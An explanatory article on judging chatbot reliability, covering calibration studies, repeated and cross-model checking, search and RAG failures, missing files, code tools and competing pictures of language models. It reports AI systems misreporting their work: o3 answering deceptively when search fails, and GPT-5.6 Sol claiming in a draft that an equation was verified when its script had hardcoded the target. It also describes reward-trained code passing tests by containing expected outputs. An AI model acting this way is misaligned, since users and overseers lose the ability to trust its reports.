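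Users can reduce the problem by asking before they reveal their own opinion, and by asking for evidence rather than a verdict. Someone in a dispute with a flatmate could describe it again as if they were the flatmate. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its verdict depends on who is telling the story. A consistent verdict is more reassuring, but it is still based only on what one person chose to include, and a second chatbot would be working from the same account. The flatmate, or a friend who knows them both, can supply details that person left out.

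## Can a user tell from the model's confidence when to check?

Most users don't have time to check everything a chatbot writes. If a model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, they could check only the answers the model was unsure of and accept the rest.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence:

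| Right answers out of 100 | Calibration |
|---|---|
| 95 | Underconfident by 15 points |
| 80 | Well calibrated |
| 60 | Overconfident by 20 points |

In the well-calibrated case, 20 answers are still wrong, and the user can't tell which 20 because all 100 have the same confidence score. To choose what to check, a user also needs the model to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

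A model's confidence can mean its token probabilities, the numbers it computes as it writes, such as 0.60 for "stove" in the kettle example. Chatbots don't normally display these. It can also mean stated confidence, the "90%" that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, which is itself generated text. Most users see only a third kind, the model's tone, which can be conveyed by words like "definitely" and "possibly" or by an unqualified statement.

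### Calibration before and after later training

The token probabilities of GPT-4's base model were a good guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability the model gave each option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with how often that option was right. The two matched closely for the base model, but much less well after later training.

Pretraining explains the good calibration, because it pushes a base model to match how often each answer appears in its training text. But suppose the model is then trained on reward alone, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance. If the model gives A with probability q, it earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points on average, which rises until q reaches 1. The training therefore pushes the model to give A every time, with a token probability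 near 100%, though A is still right only 70% of the time. The same happens when the points come from a reward model. OpenAI didn't give a cause for the decline in GPT-4's calibration, but this probably contributed.

Token probabilities are even harder to use when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and relied mainly on the confidence the models stated. The 11 models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

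That average combines overconfidence on hard tasks with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern also found in people. In one task, models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. US life tables supplied the true probability. For a guess within one year, the models stated 34% on average, and the true figure was 10%. For a guess within 20 years, they stated 81% on average, and the true figure was 92%. The five models trained to reason before answering did much better on this task. The correlation between their stated and true probabilities averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

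Models from 2026 differ widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were sums, and some asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. They used the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

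Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest in the test. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, but low accuracy alone doesn't explain Flash-Lite's result. It was right 55% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.25 if it had stated 55% confidence in every answer.

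Leading models also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six of them 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. With only the relevant documents in the folder, Claude Fable 5's answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. With irrelevant documents mixed in, such answers averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 88.9% of the time. The grading program sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gaps may be smaller.

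Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In an experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before such training and by 4.5 points after it. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Apparently the model already had information about its own reliability but didn't express it. Until developers consistently train models this way, "95% sure" will correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models.

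### Familiar names and missing details

When a chatbot declines to answer, it gives a clearer signal than any percentage. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by examining features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. The features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A question about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses them, and the model answers. They stay active when the question is about an unknown Michael Batkin, so the model declines.

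The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then quite consistently replied that he plays chess.

The default refusal comes from later training. When the researchers had the same model continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, as a base model would, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about a lesser-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had partly suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall any of his titles, and the model then produced a plausible one.

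Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, independently found features that indicate whether a model recognises a name, which makes the basic account more credible. Still, Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old, small model, and Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Newer models may judge more precisely what they know. In practice, a chatbot that says it has never heard of an obscure chemist may still invent the date of a famous chemist's minor paper.

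### Asking the same question again

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday. Anyone who asks more than once can see that kind of variation, without access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned it into a measurement. A program samples several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer despite their different tokens. In its simplest form, the measure is

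semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.28, and if all ten differ it is 2.30.

This works for invented details because a model with no information about a village postmaster will give a different surname each time. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect these arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations and describe as only a subset of hallucinations.

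Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error it makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 16 answers to each question from four fairly small open models and separated the errors that varied from those that never did. They then measured how often semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one; chance would give 50%. It did so 82% to 92% of the time for errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time for errors that never did. It can do worse than chance because an answer that never changes has zero entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

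Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, or slightly more. If this trend continues in today's much larger models, repetition will catch a smaller share of their errors.

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may cause a model to repeat the same error each time it is asked. Outdated facts could have the same effect, because a model trained to favor its most likely answer may give an old fee in every chat. Repeating a question is therefore most useful for checking obscure names, dates and figures, and least useful for widely repeated claims. Each attempt needs a new chat, because an earlier answer in the context window influences the next one.

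### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the errors that the first makes every time. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B always got wrong in the same way. Tan and colleagues also found that adding evidence from another model improved their error detectors, and that a larger model from a different series helped most.

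Leading models often disagree about real claims. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the fact-checking company Lenz had five leading models, all with web search, rate 997 claims from its users on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". All five gave the same rating on only 37% of the claims. Many of the differences were small, such as "True" against "Mostly True", but on 23% of claims two models were at least two steps apart, and on 34 claims one model chose "True" and another "False". Health claims produced the most disagreement.

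Lenz also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of all ratings were 9 or 10. A 9 from a single model is therefore a poor guide to whether the others will agree. The ratings were more informative together. Verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims where all five models gave 9 or 10, but on 54% of claims where at least one gave 6 or less.

Lenz had no correct verdicts to compare against, so its figures measure agreement and not accuracy. When one model chooses "True" and another "False", at least one must be wrong, and the claim needs checking. It is harder to say how much reassurance agreement should give, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez found an average correlation between models' results of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading, where 0 would mean no relationship. If two models are each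 wrong at rate e and their errors have correlation φ, then

P(both wrong) = e² + φe(1 − e)

When each is wrong on 20% of questions, both would be wrong on 4% of all questions if their errors were unrelated, 7% at a correlation of 0.21, and 11% at 0.43. If they give different wrong answers, the user still has the disagreement as a warning.

Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Sánchez's, perhaps because the tasks differed. Tan and colleagues had models answer trivia and science questions from memory, and models from different companies may have learned different mistakes. Sánchez's models all worked from the same documents, so one confusing document could mislead several of them. Two chatbots that search the web may likewise find the same bad page. A second model is a better check if it gets the original question without the first model's answer, because models give too much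 weight to claims in the context window.

### What readers infer from the wording

Tone is the weakest of these signals. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. When Sánchez was preparing a paper with help from Claude Fable 5, the model presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious change in tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in the model's account and went back to the source documents.

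Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well models' token probabilities and readers' judgments separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old. When one right answer was paired with one wrong answer, the right one had the higher token probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers gave it the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

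Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", which is not a meaningful difference. Most readers lacked expertise in the subjects, so they could test little of a long explanation.

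A plain statement of doubt, "I am not sure," lowered readers' confidence considerably. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, readers' estimates were closer to the truth. However, readers' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could better tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know the right ones and had no source to check.

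### Deciding what to check

Sánchez's results can be used to calculate what would happen if a user checked only the answers to which a model gave less than 90% confidence. These counts come from the harder version of the task, with irrelevant documents in the folder, and exclude a few answers without a confidence figure.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below 90% confidence | 37 | 5 |
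| Errors among them | 14 | 4 |
| Answers at 90% or above | 81 | 118 |
| Errors among them | 9 | 22 |

The user would check about a third of Fable's answers and find 14 of its 23 errors, but would check almost none of Sol's and miss 22 of its 26. Stated confidence is therefore worth asking for only if the model's percentages vary enough from answer to answer. A user can test this by asking the model how confident it is, as a percentage, on about twenty questions whose answers they already know.

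Signs of doubt deserve more weight than signs of confidence. A low confidence percentage, an answer that changes in a new chat, or a contradiction from another company's model is a good reason to check, and all three are easy to get. A high percentage or a matching second answer makes an error less likely, but a misconception common in the training text can produce both. Fable was one of the better-calibrated models in these tests, yet one in nine of its most confident answers was marked wrong. If that error rate is too high for the task, a user has to check the confident answers as well.

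## Do sources, search and tools remove the need to check?

A model usually makes fewer factual errors when it works from a document than when it works from memory, and the user can check the answer against the document. Search tools find documents automatically, and a chatbot that can run code can use a program to do arithmetic. But errors still occur, and a link beside a wrong answer can make the answer look more trustworthy.

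### Working from supplied text

Suppose a user asks when Edith Marlow, an invented person, became postmaster of a small village. Without a source, a model might spread its probability over dozens of years and give the correct year, 1931, a probability of 0.02. If the user pastes in a page of village history that mentions her appointment in 1931, that probability might rise to 0.98.

Pretraining gives models a lot of practice at this kind of copying. A news report names a minister in its first paragraph and again in its sixth, and a contract repeats its defined terms throughout. A model that can copy from earlier in the text predicts these repetitions well, which lowers its loss. Many documents also contain summaries, such as abstracts, and learning to predict these summaries teaches a model to select and condense. When a model can copy from supplied text, the number of web pages that mention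 Edith Marlow hardly matters, so supplied text should help most with the obscure facts that the model would otherwise guess.

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a query, and a program runs it and puts pages or extracts into the context window. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, often works the same way with a fixed collection, such as a company's files or a database of court judgments. The program typically cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest. The model receives only those passages, so if the answer is in a different one, the model has to either report that the answer is missing or generate one from its training.

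### How errors get in

Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot how much paid parental leave she can take. The current staff handbook gives 16 weeks to anyone with two years' service.

| What goes wrong | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong source | Answer "12 weeks", from the 2023 edition |
| The model misreads a sound source | Answer "16 weeks" and leave out the two-year condition |
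| A real citation doesn't support the claim | Add that she can split the leave into two blocks, citing a page that covers only its length |
| Memory overrides the document | Answer "18 weeks", because many other companies offer that |
| The file never arrived | Describe a typical company's policy as if it had read this one |

Models make such errors even when the search has worked. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant text still frequently contradict it or add claims it doesn't support.

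A model may make more errors from memory when a document omits something than when the document contradicts what the model has learned, as in Wang and Song's test with celebrities' namesakes. It may therefore be more likely to invent a rule about splitting leave, which the handbook doesn't mention, than to change the handbook's 16 weeks.

### Legal research and news

In 2023, companies selling legal research tools told lawyers that retrieval had dealt with hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims in a preregistered study, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance. They found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Those products are now more than two years old, so the rates are out of date.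 But the tools had large collections of genuine legal documents to search, and this evidently didn't prevent hallucinations.

Answers to questions about the news had similar problems a year later. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the resulting study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

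That figure covers much more than false statements. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues, affecting 31% of answers. In some, an assistant attributed an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, according to The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds*. In one answer, ChatGPT referred to Pope Francis as the current pope months after his death.

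The assistants were improving. ASIS International reported that the share of answers with significant issues, on questions about BBC news, fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37%. But Full Fact's daily tests still found outdated figures in 2026.

### HalluHard: the same models with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of search by testing two leading models with and without it. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and the prompt requires the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

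For the first three subjects, a checking program splits the answers into separate claims, looks up each citation and reads the full source, including PDFs. A claim fails if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support it. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. For coding, an answer fails if it uses something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up software package.

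| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Failure rates rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on coding, but these increases could be due to chance.

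Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and a source for it. A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a failure, so the share of claims that were false may be lower than the 84% failure rate.

Fan and colleagues also published separate figures for wrong citations on the research questions. Subtracting these from the overall failure rates gives the share of claims whose citation is correct but whose source doesn't support them.

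| Research questions | Citation wrong or invented | Citation sound, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search got rid of most of the wrong citations, including invented references like those that have embarrassed lawyers in court. For GPT-5.2, it barely changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. With search on, checking only that each source existed would have caught about a quarter of Opus's failures and an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

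In one such failure, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles are common online while the details appear only in the full text, so a model may have learned that a paper exists without learning much of what is in it. Search didn't fully solve this problem because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found.

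Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, so a citation repeated in a chat is no more reliable than one that appears only once.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, gives a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 with browsing, below 1% in five areas including law, tax and news. OpenAI used prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and looked for factual errors, whereas HalluHard used specialised questions and counted any claim that its citation didn't support. Both results can be right, and everyday questions are probably much less likely to produce errors than HalluHard's. The 1% is approximate because another model did the grading. When OpenAI checked a similar grader for GPT-5, people agreed with its verdicts on 75% of claims.

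Even at 1%, an answer with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of containing an error, if errors were independent.

### When the file never arrived

OpenAI tested what its models do when a file is missing by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model still answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing information or broken tools and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them.

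The improvement didn't last. OpenAI reported rates of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2 when the prompts had strict rules about the form of the answer, such as outputting only an integer. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule and give a number, which left no room to mention that the chart was missing. Its rate was 54% with looser rules. OpenAI may have changed the test after GPT-5, so these rates may not be directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%.

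Search tools can fail in the same way. When OpenAI made the browsing tool return errors, o3 gave a deceptive answer 61% of the time, GPT-5 11% and GPT-5.2 9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test in which search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT users should see fewer such answers, because OpenAI's products use standing instructions to prevent them, which the test left out.

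Models from other companies also describe images they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about missing images in 20 categories. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis based on five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. The model named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told it shows melanoma.

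A correct answer about an image doesn't prove that the model used the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six visual benchmarks, four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the training loss. If one model makes the best possible use of the image and another makes the best possible predictions without it, their average losses differ by

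loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question is "What colour is the stop sign?" and the answer is red in 98% of the training examples, a model that ignores the image has an average loss of about 0.10, and one that uses it perfectly has a loss of 0. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image. If the question is whether a traffic light is red or green, and the two are equally common, the difference in loss is 0.69.

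The training examples also never include a question whose image is missing, so the loss doesn't penalise a model for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining ten open models to answer questions paired with the right image and decline those paired with a blank or wrong one. The retraining reduced the rate of unsupported answers about blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Some retrained models also became too cautious. Four training runs of one model produced versions that declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the right image.

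A contract or spreadsheet that fails to upload could cause the same problem. People who write about the terms of a contract have usually read it, so the training text contains few examples of someone replying that the attachment is missing.

### Running code

A model that calculates 8,350 × 1.043⁷ without a tool is predicting likely digits. Writing out the steps helps, but each step is still a prediction, and an early error carries through to the later steps. With a code tool, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the result, 11,211.83, goes into the context window for the model to copy. Unlike a model, the computer multiplies unusual numbers as reliably as familiar ones.

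When a program does the calculation, the model still chooses the formula. If £8,350 earns 4.3% a year for seven years and the bank adds interest annually, the savings grow to £11,211.83. If the bank adds a twelfth of the annual rate every month, they grow to £11,276.53. A program that uses the wrong formula will run without an error message.

The data can be wrong too. Suppose a spreadsheet column contains twelve monthly sales figures with their total underneath. A program that adds the whole column will report twice the year's sales. The user can catch this with a rough estimate, or by running the program on a few rows for which they already know the answer.

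Users also need to check that the program did the calculation at all. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model knew that it hadn't. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script had set the result to the known target value instead of calculating it from the integral. Such cases are rare, but a chatbot's statement that it ran a calculation is generated text like any other. The code and its output are better evidence, and many chatbots let users open both.

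### Checking a sourced answer

The first check is whether the source exists, which usually takes one click or a search for the title. In HalluHard, the two models with search cited a nonexistent source for only 6% to 7% of claims about research, so a working link is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is correct.

The next thing to check is whether the source supports the chatbot's claim. A user can ask the model to quote the sentence it relied on, then search the source for those words. If they aren't there, the claim has no support yet. Even if they are, the surrounding sentences may contain a condition that the model left out, like the two years' service in the handbook. This check takes longer than the others. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims, or about five minutes each, because they had to understand the papers first.

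For an uploaded file, it helps to ask first for something only the file could supply, such as the heading on page 7, and compare the reply with the original. The request should also let the model report a problem. "Reply with the total, or tell me if you can't open the file" is safer than "Reply with a number only".

Finally, the source has to be current and apply to the user's case. The 2023 handbook exists and does give 12 weeks, so an answer based on it would pass the other two checks. The date, edition and country on the page usually show when a source is out of date or doesn't apply. For a fee, a law or an entitlement, the safest source is the current page of the organisation that sets it.

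## Is "text predictor" still the right picture in 2026?

A chatbot that makes up a postmaster's dates, or decodes "bun" as "bus", makes an error one would expect from a predictor of likely text. Prediction less obviously explains why a chatbot can solve a research-level mathematics problem, or why it reports a calculation it never ran. Researchers and writers have proposed several other pictures of language models. For someone deciding what to check, the best picture is the one that most helps them anticipate the errors chatbots actually make.

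### Parrots and blurry copies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because people automatically look for an intention behind fluent sentences.

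The best argument for this picture is a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published a year earlier. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen dry land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well, until the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

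On this view, a model should produce fluent nonsense whenever a good answer depends on knowledge of the world and not just familiar wording. That was a fair description of GPT-2, which gave useless replies when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus could also learn only from messages, while developers now train models on pictures and the results of running code, which connect words to things other than words. The claim about readers has held up better. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging it, much as Bender and her co-authors would have expected.

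In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared a language model to a compressed copy of the web. The essay opens with a photocopier at a German construction company that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. On one floor plan, it labelled three rooms of different sizes with the same area, 14.13 square metres. The labels were legible, so the error was easy to miss. Chiang argued that hallucinations arise in the same way, when a model fills a gap in its compressed copy with something that looks right.

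Prediction and compression are mathematically linked. A program can store text with a model's probabilities, using about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. In the kettle sentence, "stove" would take 0.74 bits and "moon" 13.3. A model with a lower loss therefore makes a smaller file.

If a model is a blurry copy of the web, it should do well on problems whose solutions are online and badly on new ones. Some older models did. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes tests in which GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did much worse on programming problems published on a practice site after the models' release or training cutoff. But the picture doesn't account for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, because a copy of the web can't contain a proof that nobody has written. The Lean and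 Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Chiang pointed out in his essay that the most compact way to store a million worked sums is to store a calculator, so a model that had to compress its training text enough might learn the rules of arithmetic. He took GPT-3's poor results on five-digit sums as evidence that it hadn't. By that test, later models are more than a blurry copy of their training text, at least in arithmetic.

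### Simulators and characters

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous author Janus, compares a base model to a physics engine. The engine in a video game computes how any object moves, and a base model computes how a text continues, whoever is speaking in it. In this picture, the same weights can produce a physicist, a liar or a bored teenager, and a falsehood may be exactly what the character would say.

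Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar view in *Nature* in 2023, using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. Its answers narrow down which objects would fit, and if the user gives up and asks for the solution, it samples an object consistent with those answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the object may change. A model that reasons before answering can write an object down at the start, but this only helps if the product keeps that text for later turns.

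In December 2025, Karpathy drew on this view to suggest treating models as simulators. Because "There is no 'you'", he recommended asking a model which group of people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say, rather than what it thinks. He added that a model that has to answer as "you" adopts a personality implied by its fine-tuning data, a milder version of his earlier remark about the average data labeler. Earlier that autumn, in a passage Willison quotes, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet.

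A role-player's statements about itself should depend on the role, and an experiment on model identity found that they do. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that eight widely used models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. In the first round of experiments, the preference vanished when researchers reached the models through the interfaces that programmers use, where the models often didn't recognise which model they were. When the researchers then told models who they were, sometimes falsely, the preference followed the assigned name even if it was false.

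A chatbot's account of its own nature or motives is therefore weak evidence about either. Later training makes one character much more likely than all others, and that character has stable habits, so "no 'you'" goes too far as a description of behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed greatly in how often they took up a user's suggestion.

Karpathy's advice may produce a wider range of arguments, but it can't add knowledge. Asking for an oncologist's view changes the tone and emphasis of an answer, but the facts still come from the same weights, so a panel of five simulated experts can all make the same mistake.

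### Problem-solvers shaped by reward

In an August 2024 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He said the obstacle was the reward, because there is no objective score for summarising an article or telling a joke, whereas a game of Go has a winner.

Developers made rapid progress where they could define a score for a model's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason training on such scores became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. The model learned to check its own work even though its intermediate reasoning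 was not scored.

Language models improved at programming fast enough to surprise people who followed their progress closely. In early 2026, Willison quoted Karpathy as saying that coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps, "basically didn't work before December".

A model trained this way should do well on tasks where a program can check the answer, even if few people have written about them. It should also use any method that earns the reward, including ones its developers didn't intend. A fixed rule is harder to fool than a reward model, but it only checks what its author thought to include, so code can pass a test by containing the expected output instead of solving the problem.

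The ungraded reasoning is an example. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning leads clearly to its answer and whether it has any influence on that answer. For the first test, a second model guessed the answer from the reasoning alone, then guessed again with the original question in view. If the two guesses differ, the reasoning doesn't settle the answer by itself. Rewarding correct answers did not guarantee either property, so a user may be convinced by displayed steps that had little to do with the result.

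### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

The parrot picture assumes that a program can predict words without representing what they are about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has disputed this with the example of a detective novel that has reached the page where the detective is about to name the culprit. He argues that predicting the next word well requires following the plot, the clues and the characters' motives.

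This argument is persuasive for a perfect predictor, but training produces an imperfect one, and the loss provides little incentive to solve the crime. With five equally likely suspects, the culprit's name adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss. A model that works out the answer and gives it a probability of 0.99 reduces this to 0.01. If the novel has 100,000 tokens with an average loss of 2, solving the crime reduces the total loss of 200,000 by only 1.6. Learning how detectives talk would reduce it far more. But reasoning about plots might also help with many other texts, so the size of the incentive is unclear, and only experiments can show what models learn.

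In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to choose legal moves more than 99.9% of the time. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games, so it hadn't simply memorised sequences.

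Li and colleagues then trained a separate program to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The program classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate below 2%. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had therefore built a representation of the board and was using it.

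Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model it also used in its study of known and unknown names. The researchers gave it a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the next line, features for "rabbit" were already active, and it wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

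A model that writes one token at a time can evidently still plan ahead. Next-token training even encourages planning, because poets choose the middle of a line to suit its last word, so a model that anticipates the last word predicts the middle better.

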